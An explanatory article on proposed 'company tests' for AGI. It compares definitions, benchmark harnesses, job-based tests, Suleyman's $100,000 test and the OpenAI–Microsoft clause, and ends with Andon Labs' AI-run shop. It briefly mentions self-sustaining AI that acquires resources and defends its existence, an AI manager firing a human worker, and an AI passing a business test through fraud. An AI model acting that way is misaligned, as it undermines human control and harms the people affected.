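# Fully automated companies as a test for artificial general intelligence

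## What AGI means and what a test of it can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence roughly as broad and capable as a human being. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition, and nobody can observe generality directly, so some people propose an economic test instead: AGI has arrived if a company can run with no human making its decisions. The idea drew wide attention in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about an AI that could build a billion-dollar business. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* A "company test" is any proposed test of AGI in which an AI has to start or run a business. Whether such a test works depends on what AGI means and on how much one feat can reveal about the system that performed it.

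### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. For example, it might read email, open a browser, pay with a bank card, check the result and choose the next step. The software around the model is called its harness. The harness supplies the tools and standing instructions, stores notes between steps, and may start other copies of the model as sub-agents to do parts of the job.

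Changing the harness can greatly change a test result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar environments without stating the rules, so the model has to work out the goal as it goes. The Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% in one that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's harness let the model keep hidden reasoning from one request to the next and carry forward a compressed record of what it had already explored. The lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone, while the higher one measures the model together with software tuned for it.

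*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and a score for the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. The paper acknowledges the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. An AI needs a harness to run a company, so a company test always measures the model and the harness together.

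### Three kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies the range of work, the level of performance and the degree of independence, but does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also from Google DeepMind, approve of the economic definition's focus on results but raise two problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. And a system creates economic value only once it is deployed, so a law or public objection could keep a fully capable system from qualifying as AGI. They would instead judge a system by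 what it could do, whether or not it is deployed.

The 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI much more bluntly, as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits (Kahn, citing The Information). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that this clause is now gone. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The charter is still on OpenAI's website, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the AGI mission without defining the term. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is much looser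 than the charter's definition.

Cognitive definitions of AGI are based on an AI's mental abilities rather than its earnings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper uses ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

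Burnell and colleagues have a similar list of ten faculties, but they compare a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence.

Both groups treat memory as essential, but they disagree about harnesses. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools towards a system's score, except on tests that a tool would spoil. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. An agent that runs a business for months by rereading its own notes might therefore get credit for memory from the first group but not the second.

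In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still led with the cognitive scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was a year old by then, so its 57% is weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

Morris and colleagues offer a graded definition of AGI. They rate a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill, and its generality by the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

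| Level | Performance required | General system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None listed |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None listed |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None listed |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | None listed |

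To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is Exceptional but narrow. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". When they revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the example systems from 2023, so the blank rows don't show whether the models of 2026 have reached those levels.

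One criticism of the grid is that its other axis classes every system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they base these degrees on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", meaning full autonomy. They argue that greater capability makes more autonomy workable, but people still choose how much to grant. Someone could use an AGI only as an adviser, or hand a company to a system that can't run it well. Whether humans make a company's decisions therefore depends on what people allow as well as what the AI can do, so a company test also has to measure how well the company performs.

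### How the definitions disagree about one system

A system could get full marks in nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and zero in long-term memory storage. It would score 90% but would not be AGI under their definition, and they describe such a system as having a kind of amnesia. If the system were then given a harness that keeps good notes, and it did most paid work better than people do, it would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. Whether it would be AGI on the graded scheme is unclear, because Morris and colleagues have not settled whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning new skills, whatever else it can do.

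Conversely, a system at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on nearly every cognitive task is a Competent AGI but falls well short of the level that Morris and colleagues read into OpenAI's charter.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a comparable exercise on a claim people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under the graded scheme, the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not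 measure how common it is.

Reactions to GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. Huang declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The economist Basil Halperin, judging by the well-educated-adult standard, said "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). However, the trial he described used an older model, GPT-5.6.

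Astra's scores can be used to argue either for or against calling it AGI. 吴 lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office workflows. Astra can also work alone for about 12 hours at a required success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). A test agreed on beforehand is appealing in large part because people can otherwise choose whichever number supports their view.

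### Operational tests

An operational test is an observable result that people agree in advance to treat as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the most famous one in 1950. He thought the question "can machines think?" was too unclear to answer, so he replaced it with a game that does not require a definition of thinking. A human judge reads a typed conversation between a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

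A program can do well at the imitation game without having the intelligence the game is meant to test. Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules and stock questions, and some users believed that it understood them. Kahn recounts that another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, officially passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 even though it lacked most human cognitive skills. Morris and colleagues conclude that in practice the game often shows how easy people are to fool.

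Eugene Goostman was a false positive, a system that passes a test without having the property being tested. A false negative is a system that has the property but fails the test. For example, a person who speaks only Finnish would fail a conversation test held in English, but that would not show that the person cannot think.

These two errors correspond to two standards of evidence, and a test can meet one without meeting the other. Passing a test is sufficient evidence of AGI if any system that passes is almost certainly AGI, which requires false positives to be very rare. Passing is necessary evidence if any system that fails is almost certainly not AGI, which requires false negatives to be very rare.

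Most tests of general ability are better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but doubt that passing all five would show that it is. If a system cannot do an ordinary task that people typically can, it does not have human-level generality. Showing that a system has it takes a very wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new ones.

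The company test, as its supporters usually state it, makes the harder kind of claim: one success is supposed to be enough.

### The likelihood ratio

Few tests can conclusively prove or disprove a hypothesis, so it helps to measure how much a result should change our confidence in it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

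Take a collection of old coins in which 1 coin in 100 is a forgery. A machine flags 90% of forgeries, but it also flags 5% of genuine coins. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. To use it, multiply the odds before the test by the ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds of forgery are 1 to 99. After a flag, they are 18 to 99, a probability of 18/117, or about 15%. The flag makes forgery far more likely, but the coin is still probably genuine. Counting coins gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 coins, the machine flags 90 of the 100 forgeries and 495 of the 9,900 genuine coins, so 90 of the 585 flagged coins, or about 15%, are forgeries.

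An unflagged coin has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability of forgery from 1% to roughly 0.1%.

The starting odds matter as much as the machine's accuracy. If half the coins were forgeries, the same flag would raise the probability to about 95%. To reach 95% from 1 in 100, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900, so the machine could wrongly flag only about one genuine coin in 2,000. Nearly all the improvement would have to come from fewer false alarms, because catching every forgery would raise the ratio only from 18 to 20.

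For a company test, the likelihood ratio compares the probability that an AGI would pass with the probability that something short of AGI would pass. Supporters tend to focus on the first probability, but the strength of the evidence usually depends more on the second, which varies with how hard the business is, how much undisclosed help people gave, how many other attempts failed without being reported, and how AGI is defined. If a system with poor memory builds a profitable company by relying on excellent notes, the result is a true positive under OpenAI's charter but a false positive under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

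### Three uses of a company test

People use company tests for three different purposes, and an objection to one often leaves the others untouched.

Some treat the test as a definition. Any AI that runs the company is then AGI, so a false positive is impossible. Contracts need triggers of this sort, and the $100 billion clause was one. But someone who defines AGI as an AI that builds a billion-dollar company cannot infer that such an AI could also teach a class or learn a new trade. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a definition for a related reason: the iPhone has generated billions of dollars and is not intelligent.

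Others use the test as evidence of AGI, which they define more broadly, for example as the abilities of a well-educated adult. False positives are then possible, and the likelihood ratio is the right tool for judging a pass. Huang has declared several times that AGI has arrived, and his declarations of March and September 2026 show how easily a speaker can move between these uses. In March he defined AGI by the company test, but when he declared it again in September, after the launch of Astra, he did not mention the billion-dollar benchmark, as Roytburg points out.

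A company test can also mark an important milestone, whether or not the AI that passes it counts as AGI. An AI that earns money, signs contracts and stays in business without human decisions would raise questions about liability, employment and control even if it could not follow the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and from "Replacement AI", which makes human labour economically obsolete. They note that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. A fully automated company might be an early form of either Self-Sustaining AI or Replacement AI.

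## The proposed tests, from holding a job to running a company

For at least two decades, people have proposed judging AI by the work it can do. The first proposals used ordinary jobs, with a human employer in charge. Later ones involved starting a business or doing the work of a whole organisation. Some proposers wanted an earlier warning than a test for AGI would give, and OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know when part of a contract would end.

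### Holding a job

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. To colleagues who might find the test far too hard, Nilsson replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage, including this reply.

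Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His sample of 22 includes computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher and roofer's helper, so an AI would need a capable robot body to pass the whole test. The graded scheme of Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. The job on Nilsson's list closest to running a business is lodging manager, but lodging managers usually answer to an owner.

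Nilsson argued that if machines had human-level intelligence, they could do most of what people do for pay. Passing his test is therefore necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient, because engineers could in principle write 1,500 separate programs that each did one job. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted his goal as a practical target in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure in full detail. Their requirements for AGI also rule out the 1,500 programs, because an agent has to take on new tasks without reprogramming. They compared reprogramming IBM's quiz-playing system Watson for work in insurance to performing brain surgery on a person who changes jobs.

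Nilsson later made the test easier to apply by proposing to check whether machines could do the jobs, even if employers had not automated them. One reason was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change also avoids the deployment problem that Morris and colleagues raise, since a law against robot paralegals would not make the robots less able to do the work.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests running Nilsson's employment test with an agreed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. No single human could pass them all. MIRI defends this apparent unfairness by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any of the exams after enough training,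 and that an AGI could train much faster. The article ranks the test as harder than two others from the period, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree as a robot student. It adopts the test only provisionally, because leading researchers had once treated chess in much the same way, and machines went on to beat the best players without becoming generally intelligent.

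In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann described a version with a real employer, called the "economic Turing test". An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann would use a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The pass mark is 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

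The weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose a town's programmers earn a total of $6 million a year, its nurses $3 million and its receptionists $1 million. An AI that could pass only as a programmer would cover 60% of the town's pay, enough to meet Mann's threshold. On Nilsson's measure, which counts kinds of job, it would score one out of three.

Mann said that he had not invented the test and that the exact thresholds did not matter much. He offered it as a test of "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes large changes in society and the economy, rather than of AGI, a term he tends to avoid. The podcast's page at Lenny's Newsletter nonetheless advertises it as a test "for knowing when we've achieved AGI".

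The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a test for AGI in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, who can use a web browser, video calls and other ordinary software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give feedback as the candidate takes calls. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

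Ng keeps the task secret until the test begins. He argues that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions, while a judge who can choose any task can probe how general the system is. This is an advantage over every company test, where developers know years ahead what kind of feat their system must produce. Ng also wanted to reduce hype. He thought companies were declaring AGI close by setting a low bar, and he said it would be good if every system failed.

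### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI runs a business instead of holding a job. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) describes giving an AI a $100,000 investment and telling it to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Suleyman wrote that chatbots had nearly passed the original Turing test without making it any clearer what AI could achieve in the world.

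The AI would have to research what might sell, design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics companies, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* adds that the product idea should be original and that the AI would list the item for sale. In Bloomberg's account, quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI also draws up the product's blueprints. An experienced online seller could already do each of these steps in 2023. Suleyman thought the hard part for an AI would be linking them, which takes planning at several levels at once and a reliable memory.

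He expected the AI to need some human help. A person would still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. Even after an AI passed the test, he imagined a small team of human managers checking its work, and he described the AIs that would follow as "semi-autonomous".

Suleyman did not present the test as a sign of AGI either. He wanted to find out what a machine could do, not whether it was "intelligent as such". He called an AI that passes "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI), a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI. Bloomberg summarized ACI as a program that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. Suleyman thought people were overlooking this stage because they argued only about present-day AI and AGI. He also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system into the real economy.

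In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, restated the test: "Can an [AI] agent take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million?" He called ACI the next big milestone on the way to AGI, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). The addition of "legally" is important because a successful fraud could have met the 2023 instruction.

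The short version has no deadline, though, and much of the difficulty of a test like this comes from its deadline. Money that earns 8% a year grows tenfold in about 30 years, so an AI could pass by buying an index fund and waiting. To multiply its money by ten in six months, it would have to earn about 47% every month.

The two versions also differ in what they count. The 2023 wording, "make $1 million", could refer to sales. An AI could spend its $100,000 on goods, sell them at cost, and repeat this ten times, which would produce $1 million in sales and no profit. The 2026 wording, turning $100,000 into $1 million, requires a gain of $900,000. Running the test would require the 2023 deadline and the stricter 2026 wording.

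### Doing the work of an organisation

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the levels from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
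5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second, according to the Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. They and other senior leaders had drawn up the scale, which they considered a work in progress, and planned to collect feedback on it. The report describes a Reasoner as matching a person with a doctorate working without tools, and an Agent as able to act for a user over several days. It does not specify an organisation size, a length of time or a pass mark for the top level.

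It was also unclear how the scale related to AGI. Axios described five levels of AGI, whereas Bloomberg described tiers on the way to it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *Misnaming and other issues* that the upper levels describe superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, even though OpenAI's benchmarks were reportedly for human-level AI.

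That objection is persuasive if a single AI worker must run a large company, since no individual could do everything that a car manufacturer does. But the manufacturer's staff have ordinary human abilities and divide the work, and thousands of copies of a human-level AI might be able to do the same if they could coordinate. Many organisations are also small, and a system that did all the work of a two-person bookkeeping firm would meet the description of level five without exceeding human ability at anything.

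OpenAI's phrase also refers to the organisation's work but does not specify who directs it. On a literal reading, an AI might reach the top level by writing all of a company's software, answering its customers and keeping its accounts, even if a human founder chose the products and set the prices.

### Generating $100 billion in profit

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft needed some definition of AGI because Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had been reached. In the 2019 deal, OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Kahn notes that OpenAI's nonprofit board was reportedly responsible at the time for deciding whether that had happened.

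The $100 billion figure came with the 2023 agreement, and The Information made it public in December 2024. It was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so it came from a limit on payouts rather than a theory of intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement added this threshold to a version of the charter's definition, so OpenAI's systems would have to meet both conditions.

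The accounts differ on whether OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI achieves AGI when it has systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. According to The Decoder's summary, the systems need to generate them. An accountant can check profits already made, and at $10 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed ten years to accumulate them. Judging whether systems are able to make $100 billion requires a forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposite interests in it, since a declaration of AGI would free OpenAI from obligations and end Microsoft's rights.

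In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to OpenAI's announcement. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed.

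Two months later, an amendment replaced the test with fixed dates and a payment cap. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same rate, which Quartz (2026) reports as 20%, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI described the amendment as a simplification, which makes sense because two companies with billions of dollars at stake can agree on a date more easily than on whether a machine is generally intelligent.

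### Building a billion-dollar company

The best-known company test came from Fridman's interview with Huang in March 2026. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman offered what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps" of AGI, an AI that could "essentially do your job". Specifically, the AI would have to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" worth more than $1 billion. It would need to innovate, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of "some agents, some humans". Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

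"I think it's now", Huang answered, and then said that AGI had been achieved. When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was possible and explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent creating a simple web service that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that went out of business soon afterwards. He said that many early internet companies had been like that, and that most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce. He was talking about OpenClaw agents, which can run on models from several AI companies.

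Huang added that people in China were already sending their agents out to find work and make money. He would not be surprised if one of them produced a digital influencer or a social app that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

These answers are consistent because they address different parts of the question. Huang said yes to the sum of money but no to the job Fridman had started with, which was Huang's own. His example also leaves out most of "start, grow, and run", because the app succeeds almost by itself and the company then closes. Kahn describes the time limit as a hedge and notes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition.

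The example also confuses revenue with value. Two billion users paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion in revenue, but Fridman had asked what the company was worth, which depends on what buyers expect it to earn in future. If they knew that the app would be gone in two months, they would pay little more than the cash the company had left after costs and taxes. The company would be worth more than $1 billion only if it kept most of a very large revenue, or if investors mistook a fad for a lasting business.

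Huang also gave no example of an agent that had done any of this. He concluded that AGI had been achieved on the grounds that a success of this kind was "not out of the question", but a company test is useful only if someone can observe the result. Even an observed success might be due to luck rather than intelligence.

Huang made his September 2026 declaration about GPT-6 Astra in a post on X, which Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6 Astra发布，黄仁勋“吃瓜* gives in full in Chinese translation. He noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that only four years separated ChatGPT from Astra. He then declared that "AGI has arrived", which Revell (2026) quoted in the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang congratulated OpenAI's team and ended by saying that 400,000 more processors were on their way. He gave no criterion for AGI, business or otherwise,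 so it is impossible to tell from the post what Astra had done that earlier models had not.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second declaration of the year. Roytburg reports that Gary Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Her article credits the billion-dollar definition to Huang, but Fridman proposed it and Huang accepted it. Huang never committed to it as his own standard, so he could drop it in September without contradicting himself.

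Roytburg also asked Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, about the March benchmark. Luria thought Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but said "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had built one.

### What the tests measure

The table compares the proposals as their authors worded them. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

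| Proposal | Start or run a business? | Scale | Duration | Humans allowed | Must be legal? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Neither; does jobs | Fraction of all human jobs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mann's economic Turing test | Neither; does jobs | 50% of jobs, weighted by money | One to three months per job | Yes, including the employer | Not stated | The employer |
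| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Neither; does set tasks | Equal to a skilled human | Several days | Yes, to train and give feedback | Not stated | A judge who designs the task |
| Suleyman's modern Turing test | Both | $100,000 into $1 million | "A few months" in 2023; not stated in 2026 | Yes, to approve, open a bank account and sign | Only in the 2026 wording | Not stated |
| OpenAI's level five | Does an organisation's work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
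| OpenAI–Microsoft threshold | Neither; systems earn profits for OpenAI | About $100 billion in total | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI; from October 2025, also an expert panel |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Both | Worth over $1 billion | Not stated | Yes, as part of the team | Not stated | Not stated |

The tests proposed by Nilsson, Mann and Ng measure capability directly, by how well the AI does the work. Mann's version uses money only to weight the jobs. OpenAI's fifth level is also about capability, but it has no pass mark, so it is closer to a description than a test.

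Fridman's test measures wealth on paper. If an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a start-up, the start-up is valued at $1 billion, even if it has no customers and no cash beyond that $10 million. Suleyman's test uses money as evidence of what an AI can do, because money can be counted. The contractual threshold, at least in the wording Willison quotes, is also about capability, but measures it entirely in profits.

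Tests of wealth have a practical advantage over tests of capability because customers and investors determine the result. They are not trying to settle an argument about AI, and may not even know that an AI is involved. In a test of capability, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as acceptable work, and those choices can favour one side. But a wealth figure combines the AI's ability with everything else that affects a business, including starting capital, timing and human help.

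Starting a business and running one are also different skills. An AI might keep an established insurer going for years without ever having an original business idea, while another might launch a hit app and then lose its customers through neglect. Suleyman and Fridman ask for both skills, but Huang's example shows that a test with no minimum period can easily leave out running the business.

No proposal in the table requires humans to be absent. Mann's AI has an employer, and Suleyman's has a human who signs documents. OpenAI's systems would have earned their $100 billion inside a company with human managers, and Fridman explicitly put people on the team. Nilsson and OpenAI's fifth level leave the question open. Of everyone who has discussed these tests, Luria came closest to describing a company without human decisions. He mentioned a business built by "an agent alone", but only as an alternative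 to one with a human founder.

The humans these tests allow could have very different amounts of power. On Fridman's team, they might pack boxes on the AI's orders or be executives who set its strategy. In Suleyman's test, the human who gives approval at "various points" could reject the AI's first three products and accept the fourth, which then earns the million. Suleyman does not say how many of these choices a human could make before the success no longer counted as the AI's.

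## What it means for a company to have no human decision-maker

None of the proposed tests requires humans to be absent, but Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, says that it already runs businesses in which no human makes decisions. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* gives the company's slogan as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson told a business conference in June 2026 that AI agents were hiring staff and managing supply chains without a single human decision-maker. Petersson's claim is about decisions, since people still stock the shelves and make the coffee. The AI manager of one shop also takes some questions to a human "Board", so whether the claim is true depends on which decisions count.

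### Three layers of decision rights

A decision right is the power to settle a given question in a company. Decision rights fall into three layers:

- **Daily operations:** what to reorder, what to charge, who works on Saturday.
- **Strategy:** what kind of goods to sell, whom to hire and dismiss, whether to open a second branch.
- **Ultimate control:** what the company is for, how much capital it gets, who runs it and when it closes.

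In a fully automated company, AI holds all the decision rights that humans would normally exercise in these layers. The company may still pay humans for physical work. For example, a worker may unpack boxes on an AI's orders but have no right to decide what is in them.

Counting decisions is a poor way to measure autonomy, because whoever has ultimate control can usually overrule the other two layers. Suppose a shop's AI sets 2,000 prices and places 300 orders in one month, while the owner makes one decision, to stop selling food. The AI has made more than 99.9% of the decisions, but the owner's decision may have had the largest effect on profits.

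The boundaries between the layers are also unclear. Setting the price of one candle is a daily decision, but a manager who cuts every price by a third has turned the shop into a discount store. Anyone running a company test therefore needs to list the decision rights beforehand and state who holds each one.

### Companies with few humans in them

A company can have no employees and still have a human making all its decisions, with no AI involved. For example, a landlord might set up a company to own one flat, then personally choose the tenants and set the rent.

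In a one-person company, one human makes the decisions and AI does the rest. Petersson seemed to have something similar in mind when he predicted that a future chief operating officer would not have "that many colleagues". At the same conference, he warned established firms about rivals that "basically have no humans in them at all". Such a firm could be fully automated, but a human owner could also make all its decisions from outside.

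A company with an AI manager and human workers is almost the reverse of a one-person company. At Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, two employees received packages, stocked the shelves and reported to the AI, according to Moneywise. If full automation means having no human decision-maker, a warehouse with 500 human workers could qualify, but a software firm run by a human founder with no other staff would not.

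The hardest arrangement to classify is a company whose human owner has every power and never uses it.

### An owner who never intervenes

Suppose a woman puts $50,000 into a company, hands it to an AI to run and keeps the legal power to close it. If she gives no orders for the next five years, it is not obvious whether she is one of the company's decision-makers.

A person who can close the company but has never done so might still count as a decision-maker, because her power can change the AI's behaviour even if she never uses it. An AI told that she will close the company after a loss of $10,000 may avoid risks that it would otherwise take. Her silence may also be a form of approval, since she makes a decision each month if she reads the accounts and chooses to leave the AI alone.

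People do not usually call someone a decision-maker for holding a power they never use. Someone who owns a few shares in a carmaker can vote at its meetings, but nobody credits that person with designing the cars. Courts and governments can also close almost any company. If every unused power counted, no company could be free of human decision-makers, and the condition would be useless.

An owner who could stop the company but neither acts nor watches should not disqualify it from a test of AI. The test depends on whether human decisions helped to produce the result, and such an owner contributes almost nothing to it after the start. Her power to stop the company still matters for questions of responsibility.

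Five years without intervention by the owner is good evidence of a company's independence only if something went wrong during that time. If sales were steady and no supplier failed, even an anxious owner would have had little reason to step in. The evidence is stronger if the company lost money for several months and the owner still did nothing. It also helps if she commits beforehand to stay out and names any exceptions, such as illegal conduct.

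Someone also has to give the AI its first instruction and its first money. That can't disqualify the AI either, because human founders often start with an investor's money and a promise about what they will do with it. But a person who later rescues the company with a second payment, or gives it a new goal, is exercising ultimate control.

### Luna and its Board

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna's task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna, which runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude model, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

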